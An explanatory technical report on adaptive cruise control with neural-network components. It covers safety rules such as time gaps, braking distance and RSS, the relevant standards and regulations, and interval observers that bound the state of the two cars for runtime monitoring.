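# Adaptive cruise control with learned components: how runtime bounds can enhance vehicle safety

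## What is adaptive cruise control, and which parts of it can be learned?

Adaptive cruise control is a driver-assistance function that regulates a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. Conventional cruise control holds one speed and leaves the driver to brake for slower traffic. The adaptive version adds a forward-looking sensor and lets a controller operate the engine and, in most cars, the brakes. Carmakers introduced it in the 1990s, at first with laser sensors and without automatic braking. They also began using radar in 1999.

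Engineers can write the control rules by hand or train a neural network, a function with many numbers that training adjusts to fit data. The network may choose the acceleration or estimate the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Because nobody wrote the network's rules, engineers can't establish its safety by reading them. One response is a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system as the car drives. It computes lower and upper bounds on positions, speeds and accelerations, and can warn or brake once those bounds no longer guarantee safety.

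### Two modes and one loop

The ego car is the car under control, and the lead car is the car directly ahead of it. In speed control, the ego car travels at the set speed, which the driver selects. In spacing control, it keeps a distance behind the lead car that grows with its own speed. Drivers choose this distance as a time gap, which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for these systems, defines as the bumper-to-bumper distance divided by the ego car's speed. The standard also treats the set speed as a maximum. In Toyota's *Dynamic radar cruise control*, a chapter of an owner's manual, the four standard settings range from about 25 to 60 m at 100 km/h, which is roughly 0.9 to 2.2 seconds.

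The switch between the modes can be a single comparison. In *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example from the engineering software company MathWorks, the controller tracks the set speed if the measured distance is at least the safe distance, and otherwise restores the safe distance. The example simulates a lead car that speeds up and slows down in a regular wave. The ego car accelerates at full throttle for 3 seconds, eases off behind the lead car, and holds its set speed from second 13 to second 25. Then the lead car slows, and the ego car stops tracking its set speed for the next 20 seconds to keep its distance.

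The distance to the car ahead comes from radar, lidar, cameras or a combination. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echo, and lidar does the same with laser pulses. With cameras, software estimates the distance from the car's size and motion in the image, or from the difference between two camera views. All of these readings contain errors. In MathWorks' *adaptive cruise control with sensor fusion*, which merges readings from several sensors, the measured distance spikes when another car cuts in or leaves the lane.

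Two controllers usually handle the next step. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes an upper-level controller that computes the desired acceleration and a lower-level one that turns it into throttle and brake commands. The upper level is commonly a PID controller, a hand-written formula that adds up three terms: the present error in speed or distance, the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change. The car then moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats, ten times a second in the MathWorks simulation.

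### What the driver still does

The driver remains responsible for driving while adaptive cruise control is on. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, groups it with features that assist the driver, who must stay fully attentive. Toyota states that safe driving is solely the driver's responsibility and that the function does not prevent collisions with vehicles ahead. If the function does not brake enough, a buzzer sounds and the driver has to brake.

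Honda warns in *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow* that adaptive cruise control's limited braking may not avoid a collision with a vehicle that stops quickly. Volvo Cars says in *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations* that at high speed the system can misinterpret a stationary queue and fail to slow down. The current ISO standard does not require the system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, and the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, keeps that exemption.

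### The two-car model

Research on monitors for learned cruise control has relied on a small simulation model. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, used it, and so did Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*. Two cars drive in a straight line. Three numbers describe each of them: position p, speed v and acceleration a, with the subscript l for the lead car and e for the ego car. The gap is d = p_l − p_e. Each car obeys the same three equations, in which a prime marks the rate of change over time:

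p' = v

v' = a

a' = −2a + 2u − μv²

The first two lines define speed and acceleration. The third separates the acceleration the controller commands, u, from the car's actual acceleration, a. Engines and brakes take time to respond, and the terms −2a + 2u represent this actuator lag: the further a is from u, the faster a moves towards u. After a sudden command, the car delivers about 63% of the requested change in acceleration within half a second and 95% within a second and a half. Because of this lag, a car whose controller commands full braking of 3 m/s² is soon travelling about 1.5 m/s faster than a car with instant brakes would be, and the difference remains while both are braking.

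The last term, μv², represents friction and grows with the square of the speed. Its effect here is small, and at 30 m/s it lowers the acceleration the car settles at by 0.045 m/s².

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Set speed | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | The speed the driver selects |
| Time gap | 1.4 s | Travel time that sets the speed-dependent part of the distance |
| Standstill distance | 10 m | Distance that remains when both cars stand still |
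| Acceleration range | −3 to 2 m/s² | Hardest braking and strongest acceleration |
| Friction parameter μ | 0.0001 | Strength of the term that grows with speed |

The ego car aims for a gap of 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 m at the set speed. Lan and colleagues start their simulation with both cars at 20 m/s and a gap of 40 m. The target gap at that speed is 38 m, 2 m less than the actual gap, so the ego car begins in speed control.

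In the model, the ego car measures the gap, the relative speed v_l − v_e and its own speed, but it has no measurement of the lead car's acceleration or of what the lead driver will do next. Xiang therefore assumes only that the lead car's command stays between −3 and 2 m/s². This is reasonable in ordinary traffic but false in an emergency, when a driver on a dry road can brake more than twice as hard as that.

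### Three places for a learned component

A learned component is any part whose behaviour comes from training on data. In adaptive cruise control, it can serve as the controller, the perception system that supplies the controller's inputs, or the predictor of what the lead car will do.

Xiang's network is a learned controller that takes five numbers (the gap, the relative speed, the ego car's speed, the set speed and the time gap) and returns the commanded acceleration. It has two hidden layers between input and output, each with 20 neurons (simple computing units). Lan and colleagues use hidden layers of ten neurons each. These networks are tiny, which affects how quickly a monitor can compute bounds on their output.

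Such a controller can learn by trial and error. In MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control*, a network drives the simulated ego car through 500 episodes of up to 60 seconds. Every tenth of a second, it receives a score that falls as the squared speed error and squared acceleration command increase, and includes a bonus when the speed error is small. The score has no term for the gap to the lead car, so the gap affects training only indirectly. When the gap is too short, the target speed drops to the lead car's speed if that is lower, and the episode ends if the gap falls below zero.

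Perception, which comes one step earlier in the loop, can also be learned. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a simulated car that uses YOLO, an object-detection network, to find the lead car and a second network, LaneNet, to find the lane. A depth camera measures the distance to the detected car. Tesla already sells cars whose cruise control uses neural networks to process camera images.

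Miao and colleagues combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 scenarios. When the simulator supplied the true distances and lane positions, all 54 ended safely. With learned perception, 45 ended in a collision or a departure from the lane. The nine safe runs were the ones in clear weather. The researchers chose the other five weather settings to be extreme, so these results don't show how often the system would fail on real roads. The controllers were the same in both sets of runs, so the failures were due to the learned perception.

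A network could learn to predict what the lead car will do next. For example, it could use the lead car's speed over the past three seconds to forecast its speed over the next five, so that the ego car eases off before the gap shrinks. In the two-car model, this forecast would replace the assumption that the lead car's acceleration command lies between −3 and 2 m/s². A correct forecast allows smoother driving at shorter distances, but a wrong one removes the safety margin that the cautious assumption provided.

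The three components need different safeguards. Xiang and Lan and colleagues replace the controller with a network and assume that the measurements are exact or nearly exact. Their results therefore apply to a car with camera-based perception only if someone can bound the camera's errors.

### Why tests leave doubt

One reason to doubt a learned controller that has passed many tests is that the tests cover only a small share of the situations it could face. In MathWorks' training example, only the lead car's starting position changes between episodes, in whole metres from 41 to 100, which gives 60 starting situations, all with the same initial lead-car speed. The network visits many more states as it drives, but a controller with five inputs and a hundred distinguishable values for each has ten billion possible input combinations. Test results reveal little about the combinations between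 and beyond those tested unless something is known about how the network behaves there.

An engineer can often argue that a hand-written formula such as PID gives similar outputs for similar inputs. That is harder to argue for a neural network. Xiang points out that a slight change to the input of a well-trained network can produce a completely wrong result, and that sensor noise makes slight changes unavoidable. The evidence for such errors comes mainly from image classifiers, which take thousands of pixels as input. The warning applies more strongly to camera perception than to a controller with five inputs and 40 neurons, although a small network can also have regions where the output changes sharply and that tests missed.

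Lan and colleagues note that deviations in the network's output propagate and accumulate around the feedback loop. Tests of the network alone do not show this effect. If the commanded acceleration is 0.1 m/s² too high for ten seconds, the ego car ends up driving 1 m/s too fast and loses 5 m of its gap, and these altered values become the network's next inputs. The loop usually corrects itself because a shorter gap calls for braking, but this is not assured if the new inputs lie outside what training covered.

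### Checking before deployment and monitoring at runtime

Mathematical analysis can cover cases that no test has tried, and engineers can do it before deployment. With reachability analysis, they start from a set of initial states and compute a set that contains every state the system can enter. If this set includes no unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model. The computation can take a long time; Xiang cites properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that took more than 100 hours to verify. It has become much faster for small cruise controllers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports repairs that took between 3 and 163 seconds on server hardware, depending on how much safety information the method had. The repaired controllers were certified as safe for unlimited time.

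Lan and colleagues argue that, speed aside, an offline analysis cannot respond to disturbances, measurement noise or faults that appear on the road. A proof covers the car as modelled, so it does not reveal that a sensor has since drifted.

A runtime monitor has to cover only the journey in progress, rather than every possible journey, and it receives new measurements at every step. It uses these measurements, the equations of motion and the network's weights to compute state bounds, which are a lower and an upper value for each quantity that describes the cars. It then compares the bounds with a safety property, a condition that must hold at all times, such as a minimum gap. If the minimum is 38 m and the bounds put the gap between 39 and 41 m, the property holds. If they put it between 37 and 43 m, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be too close or the bounds may simply be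 too wide. Lan and colleagues treat safety as undefined in this case and consider it grounds for an alert.

This reasoning works only if the bounds are sound, meaning that they always contain the true value when the stated assumptions hold. Lan and colleagues assume, among other things, that the initial state lies within a known range and that disturbances and measurement noise stay within known limits. Under these assumptions, a sound monitor may raise false alarms, but it cannot report that a property is satisfied when the car is violating it.

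A monitor's bounds can be sound but too wide to be useful. Xiang warns that without a further stability condition, an observer can produce bounds that widen without limit. Soundness also depends on the engineers' assumptions. If fog pushes a camera's error past the limit they assumed, the true gap can lie outside the bounds even though the monitor is running as designed. Such a limit is hard to state because, according to Miao and colleagues, the boundary between conditions where learned perception works and conditions where it fails is "poorly characterized".

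## What must be true for a following car to be safe?

Engineers can choose which of several safety properties a monitor checks. For two cars that both drive at 30 m/s, the required gap ranges from zero to about 145 m, depending on the property. A weak property is easy to satisfy, but a car might not violate it until it is too late for braking to help. Strong properties leave room to brake but require longer gaps than carmakers offer.

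### Collisions, fixed gaps and time gaps

The weakest safety property is that the cars do not collide, d > 0. The two-car model treats each car as a point, and if p marks the car's centre, the bumpers already touch when d equals one car length. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) therefore requires the two points to stay at least one car length apart. The calculations below instead take d as the free road between the bumpers. The condition d > 0 cannot serve as an alarm on its own, because it does not fail until the moment of impact.

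A fixed minimum gap adds a buffer, and published studies use values such as 5 m and 10 m. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) requires a gap of more than 10 m. In its example, the lead car holds 50 km/h, and the ego car starts 95 m behind it at 36 km/h. A faulty controller keeps commanding acceleration until the gap falls below 10 m. The paper then adds a program that corrects the commands. To preserve the 10 m gap, the program blocks acceleration whenever the gap is under 100 m, which is a much stricter condition than the 10 m requirement itself. A 10 m buffer is small at motorway speed, because a car travelling at 30 m/s covers it in a third of a second.

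The time-gap rule, d ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_e, turns the controller's target distance in the two-car model into a safety property. The rule omits the lead car's speed, so an ego car driving at 30 m/s, 52 m behind a stationary queue, satisfies it exactly. Braking at 3 m/s², the ego car would need 150 m to stop, so it would hit the queue at 24 m/s (87 km/h).

### The braking-distance rule

The braking-distance rule requires that the ego car could still stop in time if the lead driver braked as hard as possible, starting now. The rule depends on three assumed values: the reaction delay ρ, the lead car's hardest braking β_l, and the braking β_e that the ego car can rely on.

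A car that brakes at a constant rate β from speed v needs v/β seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2β). The ego car also travels v_e·ρ before its brakes act. The two cars therefore cover these distances before they stand still:

ego car: v_e·ρ + v_e²/(2β_e)

lead car: v_l²/(2β_l)

The ego car stops behind the lead car if the gap is larger than the difference:

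d > v_e·ρ + v_e²/(2β_e) − v_l²/(2β_l)

Comparing the cars' stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot touch before they stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, prove this for an ego car that brakes less hard than the lead car. After the two speeds become equal, the lead car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The smallest gap is therefore at either the start or the end.

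The proof fails if the ego car brakes harder than the lead car. Suppose the ego car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s and the lead car at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s. The ego car needs 56 m to stop and the lead car 67 m, so the formula requires no gap. But the ego car starts 10 m/s faster and gains 10 m on the lead car before their speeds match. If the gap were less than 10 m, the ego car would hit the lead car before either car stopped.

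### A worked example: 3 or 8 m/s²?

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The ego car reacts without delay but is limited to braking at 3 m/s². The lead car stops after 56.25 m and the ego car after 150 m, so the ego car needs a gap of 93.75 m. The time-gap rule requires only 52 m. Starting 52 m behind, the ego car would hit the stationary lead car after 4.7 seconds at 16 m/s (57 km/h).

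If the ego car also brakes at 8 m/s² and reacts without delay, both cars stop after 56.25 m and the gap never shrinks, so any positive gap is enough. With the same braking, the 52 m gap would cover a delay of 1.7 seconds. Without a delay, the ego car would have to brake at about 4.2 m/s² to stop before closing the 52 m gap.

Whether the time-gap rule is safe therefore depends on how hard each car is assumed to be able to brake. Xiang and Lan and colleagues limit both cars' braking to 3 m/s². The rule is then safe at equal speeds, because the gap only has to cover the reaction delay. It is unsafe if the lead car can brake much harder than the ego car.

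Which rule requires the larger gap also depends on speed. If both cars start at the same speed and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car at 3 m/s², the braking-distance rule requires a smaller gap than the time-gap rule up to about 67 km/h and a larger one above that. A monitor that has to guarantee both properties must check both rules.

The actuator lag in the two-car model adds almost 15 m to the ego car's stopping distance from 30 m/s, about as much as a half-second delay. The same lag in the lead car would add 14 m to that car's stopping distance, offsetting nearly all of the ego car's increase. Engineers can count on this offset only if they know how quickly the lead car's brakes respond.

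The 3 m/s² in this example limits the controller's commands. It is not a safety property, because it places no condition on where the cars are, and a car can obey it throughout and still crash. But the limit enters the safety calculation as β_e, so a tighter limit on braking lengthens the gap the car needs.

Passengers dislike hard or jerky braking, and drivers behind may not expect it, but the car can exceed a comfort limit in an emergency. Engineers must therefore decide whether the monitor may use the car's full brakes or only the cruise control's gentle braking. In the example, the required gap is almost nothing with full braking and 93.75 m with gentle braking.

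### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version of the braking-distance rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye to turn the legal duty of care into formulas. A car boxed in by traffic can't stop others from hitting it, so RSS aims only for a car that never causes an accident. One of its five basic rules is not to hit anyone from behind.

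The RSS formula adds one pessimistic assumption to the derivation above: the ego car may still be accelerating, at up to α, during the reaction delay. In this report's notation, the safe distance is

d_min = v_e·ρ + ½·α·ρ² + (v_e + α·ρ)²/(2β_e) − v_l²/(2β_l)

or zero if the result is negative. The second term is the extra distance the ego car covers while it accelerates. The third is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has then reached. With α = 0, the formula becomes the simpler rule.

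| Property, with both cars at 30 m/s | Assumptions | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | None | More than 0 m |
| Fixed minimum gap | None | 10 m |
| Time-gap rule | 1.4 s plus 10 m | 52 m |
| Braking-distance rule | Lead car brakes at 8 m/s², ego car at 8 m/s², no delay | More than 0 m |
| Braking-distance rule | Lead car brakes at 8 m/s², ego car at 3 m/s², no delay | 93.75 m |
| Braking-distance rule | As above, with a delay of 1 s | 123.75 m |
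| RSS | As above, with the ego car accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay | 145.4 m |

RSS also specifies how the car must respond when the gap is below the safe distance, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a dangerous situation. The ego car may accelerate by at most α during the delay, which starts when the situation becomes dangerous. It must then brake at β_e or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the danger ends.

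They prove that this prevents rear-end collisions by considering each dangerous episode in turn. At the start of an episode, the gap is just large enough for the prescribed response. That response brings the ego car either back to a safe distance or to a stop behind the lead car, so the next episode also begins without a collision. The result holds only if the lead car never brakes harder than β_l and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, has separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. It assumes that a car must stop and change gear to switch between these cases.

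Prebet and colleagues reach a closely related condition with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their model the ego car's controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the lead driver may change acceleration at any time. If the ego car will still be moving after T seconds, its stopping distance grows by

(1 + a_e/β_e)·(v_e·T + ½·a_e·T²)

where a_e is the acceleration the controller has just chosen. If a_e equals α and T equals ρ, the result is the RSS distance. The practical difference is that RSS reserves room for the strongest acceleration the car might choose, while this condition uses the actual choice. A monitor can therefore judge each command separately. With T at 1 second and the other values as in the table, holding the speed requires 123.75 m, accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 145.4 m, and braking gently at 1 m/s² requires 113.4 m. At a gap of 130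 m, the monitor could let the ego car hold its speed but would have to reject the acceleration.

### Distance limits in standards and regulations

Cruise control standards use time gaps. ISO requires the shortest selectable time gap to be at least 0.8 seconds, which is 24 m at 30 m/s. Above 8 m/s, a car must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. These limits apply to steady following. When traffic changes, the gap may temporarily fall below the minimum, but the system must then restore it.

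The standard's braking requirement for following a car that stops is modest. If a system is designed to stop behind other vehicles, it must be able to do so from steady following when the lead car stops gradually from a speed below 10 m/s. The manufacturer must state the system's deceleration capability in the owner's manual. The 2018 edition is still the published one, and public comment on ISO's draft of its successor closed in August 2026.

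UN regulations differ depending on whether a person or the system is driving. Regulation No. 157, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane until they hand control back. For passenger cars, the minimum time gap rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 m at that speed. For heavy lorries and buses, it reaches 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h, or 40 m. Above 60 km/h, vehicles must keep the minimum distance set by the country they are driving in.

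Regulation No. 157 also requires the ego car to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes at full force, unless that car has just cut in and shortened the gap. When both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, 26.7 m apart, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego car would have to brake at about 3.2 m/s² if it reacted at once, or 3.9 m/s² after a half-second delay. The permitted gap is therefore safe only for a car that can brake harder than the limit in the two-car model.

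For cut-ins, the regulation has a formula based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference v_rel. If the car that cuts in is slower and holds its speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Multiplying both sides by v_rel gives a braking-distance rule, d > v_rel²/12 + 0.35·v_rel. It corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 11.8 m. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

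Regulation No. 171 applies to systems that assist with both speed and steering while the driver stays engaged. The original text (UNECE, 2024) sets no minimum following distance of its own but requires the system to help the driver comply with national rules. Passenger cars and vans can meet this requirement by permanently displaying the current distance setting, or by informing the driver at first activation if the setting is below 2 seconds. Deceleration must remain "manageable" for the driver and surrounding traffic unless safety requires harder braking, but the text gives no numerical limit. A notice from the United Nations (2025) announced amendments to the regulation.

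### Safe now, but already lost

A car can satisfy a property now and still be unable to keep satisfying it. In the worked example with a 60 m gap, the cars have not collided, and the gap exceeds both the fixed minimum of 10 m and the 52 m required by the time-gap rule. But if the lead driver now brakes at 8 m/s², an ego car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² will crash whatever its controller does.

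Control theorists use a controlled invariant set to identify states from which the following car can remain safe. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, define it as a set of safe states where, from every state, some permitted command keeps the next state in the set, whatever the lead car does within its assumed limits. Because the next state is also in the set, such a command exists at every later step, so the car can remain safe for ever. Algorithms can compute the largest such set from a model of the cars.

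The states outside that largest set either already violate the property or are lost, which means no choice of commands can guarantee safety. In a lost state, the ego car may still avoid a crash, for instance if the lead driver in the example never brakes, but its safety depends on that driver and no controller can change that. Prebet and colleagues exclude such states as starting points for their proof.

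For the braking-distance rule without a delay, a short calculation shows why it yields a controlled invariant set. Call the distance to spare m:

m = d + v_l²/(2β_l) − v_e²/(2β_e)

If the ego car brakes at β_e, m changes at the rate

m' = v_l·(1 + a_l/β_l)

The lead car's acceleration a_l is never below −β_l, so this rate is never negative, and m cannot shrink while the following car brakes fully, whatever the lead driver does. If β_e is no larger than β_l, a following car that starts with a positive gap and a positive m can keep both positive.

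The time-gap rule lacks this feature when the lead car can brake much harder than the ego car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 52 m apart, when the lead car starts braking at 8 m/s² and the ego car at 3 m/s². At first the ego car's margin over the required distance grows, because that distance falls with its speed. But after 1.7 seconds it breaks the rule, and 3 seconds later it crashes. A monitor that waited for the violation would raise the alarm too late, because the crash was already unavoidable when the cars began braking.

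The invariant set also lets a monitor check safety using only bounds on the gap and the two speeds. Sonmez and colleagues rely on the fact that a larger gap, a slower ego car and a faster lead car are always at least as safe. The monitor can therefore check a single worst case, which combines the smallest gap, the highest ego speed and the lowest lead speed within the bounds. Suppose the bounds put the gap between 95 and 99 m and both speeds between 29.5 and 30.5 m/s. The worst case requires a gap of 100.7 m, so the monitor cannot confirm safety, even if the true gap is 97 m and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, which is safe with room to spare. The uncertainty of half a metre per second in each speed adds 7 m to the required gap.

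The two cars' speeds and the distance between them are not always enough to describe the state. Sonmez and colleagues also test a cruise-control model with two more variables, one for the state of each car's actuator. At the same speed, a car that is still accelerating when the brake command arrives needs more room than one that is already slowing down.

### The cost of assuming the worst

A gap of 93.75 m at 30 m/s is a time gap of 3.1 seconds. At 100 km/h, the same assumptions require a gap of 80 m, but Toyota's longest standard setting is about 60 m. A monitor enforcing this rule would therefore reject all of Toyota's standard settings at that speed.

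The ego car can't measure the strength of the lead car's brakes, so engineers must assume a value. Assuming that the lead car brakes less hard shortens the required gap. At 5 m/s² instead of 8, the distance in the example falls from 93.75 to 60 m, but the guarantee no longer covers a full emergency stop. If the assumed braking has no upper limit, the ego car must treat every lead car as if it were standing still, which prevents normal traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others, and they suggest different values for wet or icy roads.

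Long gaps also leave room for other cars to move in. Suppose the ego car follows at 94 m and another car enters 45 m ahead of it, also at 30 m/s. The gap is now 49 m too short. Under the strict response, the ego car brakes at 3 m/s² for 1.6 seconds and slows to 25 m/s before it satisfies the rule again, even though the other car never braked. The driver behind the ego car then has to react.

Regulation No. 157 is less strict. After a cut-in, it requires the automated car to restore its following distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. If the ego car in the example braked at only 1 m/s², it would satisfy the rule again after 4.3 seconds instead of 1.6. The drive would be smoother, but for those extra 2.7 seconds a sudden stop by the car that cut in could cause a crash.

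## How does a monitor compute bounds on the state of the cars?

To check the braking-distance rule, a monitor needs bounds on the gap and on both cars' speeds. Sensor readings provide some of these. If a radar's error never exceeds half a metre, a reading of 50 m puts the gap between 49.5 and 50.5 m. But a reading applies only to a single moment, and the sensors in Xiang's version of the two-car model do not measure either car's acceleration. An interval observer computes the missing bounds by simulating the cars while they drive.

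### Two copies of the model

An observer is a simulation that runs beside a real system and uses measurements to stay close to it. To write one down, collect the six quantities of the two-car model in a state x = (p_l, v_l, a_l, p_e, v_e, a_e). The equations of motion and the sensor readings y then take this form:

x' = A·x + f + Φ

y = C·x

The matrix A holds the fixed coefficients, such as the −2 in the actuator lag. The term f is the friction, and Φ contains the acceleration commands from the lead driver and the network. The matrix C selects what the sensors measure, which in Xiang's case is the ego car's speed, the gap and the relative speed.

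An ordinary observer simulates one copy of the state, x̂, and adds the correction L·(y − C·x̂) to its rate of change. The term in parentheses is the difference between the actual readings, y, and the readings predicted from the copy, C·x̂. If the measured gap between the cars is larger than the simulated one, the correction can move the simulated cars apart. The observer gain L sets how strong the correction is.

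A single copy gives an estimate but no limit on its error. Xiang's interval observer therefore runs two copies, one meant to stay below the true state and one above it:

x_low' = A·x_low + f_low + Φ_low + L_low·(y − C·x_low)

x_up' = A·x_up + f_up + Φ_up + L_up·(y − C·x_up)

For each uncertain quantity in the model, the lower copy uses the smallest possible value and the upper copy uses the largest. The lead driver's command lies between −3 and 2 m/s², so the lower copy simulates a lead car that always brakes at 3 m/s² and the upper copy simulates one that always accelerates at 2 m/s². Both copies receive the same readings. The true state must lie between the states of the two copies at the start.

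### Why the true state stays between them

Call the two errors e_low = x − x_low and e_up = x_up − x. The bounds are correct as long as no entry of either error is negative. Because y equals C·x when the sensors are exact, subtracting the lower copy's equation from the true one gives

e_low' = (A − L_low·C)·e_low + (f − f_low) + (Φ − Φ_low)

The upper error obeys the same kind of equation. The two brackets are never negative, because f_low and Φ_low are lower bounds.

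Suppose one entry of e_low is about to drop below zero. At that moment it equals zero and the other entries are zero or more. The entry's own coefficient, on the diagonal of A − L_low·C, multiplies zero, so it adds nothing to the entry's rate of change. The off-diagonal coefficients multiply the other entries. If none of those coefficients is negative, every contribution is zero or positive, so the entry cannot fall below zero. A matrix with no negative off-diagonal entries is a Metzler matrix, and Xiang's proof requires both A − L_low·C and A − L_up·C to be Metzler.

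The diagonal entries may be negative, and engineers want them to be, because a negative diagonal entry makes an error shrink.

### Auxiliary networks

The observer still needs Φ_low and Φ_up for the neural network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant q and passes the sum through an activation function φ. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and q = 0, whose first input is between 1 and 2 and whose second is between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the first input is 2 and the second is 0, which gives 2·2 − 1·0 = 4. It is smallest when both inputs are 1, which gives 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. The sum therefore lies in [1, 4].

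The same rule works for a whole layer. Split its weight matrix W into W_pos, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W_neg, which keeps the negative ones. If the layer's inputs lie between z_low and z_up, its outputs lie between

φ(W_pos·z_low + W_neg·z_up + q)

and

φ(W_pos·z_up + W_neg·z_low + q)

This step requires an activation function that never decreases, meaning that a larger sum cannot produce a smaller output. Common activation functions meet this requirement, including tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the neuron above, ReLU leaves the range [1, 4] unchanged, but it would change [−3, 4] to [0, 4].

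Applying the rule to each layer in turn gives two auxiliary networks, one for each bound. They use the original weights and need no training. Each weight appears once in each auxiliary network, so computing both bounds takes about as much work as running the original network twice. For a controller with five inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, that is roughly a thousand multiplications.

The bounds are sound but can be far too wide. Suppose two hidden ReLU neurons both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but the auxiliary networks give [−1, 1]. Their lower bound subtracts the second neuron's maximum from the first neuron's minimum, even though the two neurons always have the same value. Lan and colleagues attribute the loose intervals to ignoring such dependencies between neurons. The excess width can grow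 from layer to layer.

### Choosing the gains

The sign condition keeps the bounds on the correct sides of the true state, but it does not stop them from drifting apart. Xiang adds a second condition for that. Give each of the six quantities a positive weight and let V be the weighted sum of all the errors in both copies. The gains must ensure that

V' ≤ −λ·V + θ

for some positive λ, where θ collects the uncertainty that never goes away, such as the range of the lead driver's command. V then shrinks until it is no larger than θ/λ.

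The conditions contain products of the unknown weights and gains. Xiang makes every condition linear by treating each product as one new unknown, and recovers the gains afterwards by dividing by the weights. Engineers solve the resulting linear program once, before the car drives, and standard software does this quickly.

Xiang's worked example has two state variables:

x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂ + Φ₁

x₂' = 3x₁ − 5x₂ + Φ₂

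A sensor measures only x₂. The network has five hidden neurons and takes both state variables and an outside signal as inputs. For the lower copy, Xiang obtains a gain of 0 to correct x₁ and 12.04 to correct x₂. For the upper copy, the corresponding gains are 1 and 8.00. The off-diagonal coefficients in the lower copy remain 1 and 3. In the upper copy, the x₁ gain of 1 reduces the coefficient of x₂ in the first equation from 1 to 0, so a larger gain would make that coefficient negative and break the sign condition.

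The network makes strong corrections necessary. Multiplying the absolute values of its weights through the layers shows that an error of 1 in x₂ can widen the bounds on its two outputs by up to 2.18 and 3.22. An error of 1 in x₁ can widen them by up to 0.71 and 1.19. Give x₁ the weight 1 and x₂ the weight 0.27. In the lower copy, an error of 1 in x₂ then changes V at a rate of at most

1·(1 + 2.18) + 0.27·(−17.04 + 3.22) = −0.55

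The corresponding rate for x₁ is −0.16. Both rates are negative, so the errors shrink until only uncertainty in the outside signal separates the bounds. Without the correction, the weight of x₂ would have to be at least 1.79 to offset the errors in x₂ and at most 0.31 to offset those in x₁, which is impossible.

The calculation is simpler if the network takes only measured quantities as inputs, as a cruise controller normally does. Both auxiliary networks then receive the same exact readings and produce the same output. The network therefore adds nothing to the distance between the copies, and the linear program doesn't need to include it. Xiang points out that the gains then depend only on the car's dynamics, however large the network is. Engineers could retrain the controller and keep the gains, as long as they gave the auxiliary networks the new weights.

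A linear program can also have no solution. For example, if the sensors measure only the gap and the two speeds, moving both cars forward by 10 m changes none of the readings, so no gain can correct an estimate that places both cars 10 m too far forward.

### What the sign condition costs

The sign condition rules out some useful corrections. An ordinary observer raises its estimate of the lead car's acceleration, a_l, when the car's measured speed exceeds the simulated speed. An interval observer cannot make this correction, because it would put a negative number off the diagonal of A − L·C. Without it, the bounds on a_l settle at −3 and 2 m/s², the range already assumed for the driver's commands.

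Xiang mentions a change of variables as a way to relax the condition. Suppose the monitor knows the lead car's speed exactly, and ignore friction. Instead of a_l, the observer can track the combination z = a_l − 18·v_l, which obeys

z' = −20·z − 360·v_l + 2·u_l

where u_l is the lead driver's command. That command is the only uncertain term. The range of 2·u_l is 10 m/s² wide, so the bounds on z settle 10/20 = 0.5 apart. Adding 18·v_l back gives bounds on a_l that are 0.5 m/s² apart instead of 5.

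The factor 18 also multiplies measurement errors. If the speed readings can be wrong by 0.1 m/s in either direction, the bounds on a_l end up 7.7 m/s² apart, which is worse than the original assumption. A factor of 3 reduces this to 3.2 m/s². Engineers therefore need to know how accurate the sensors are before choosing the variables and the gains.

### Disturbances and measurement noise

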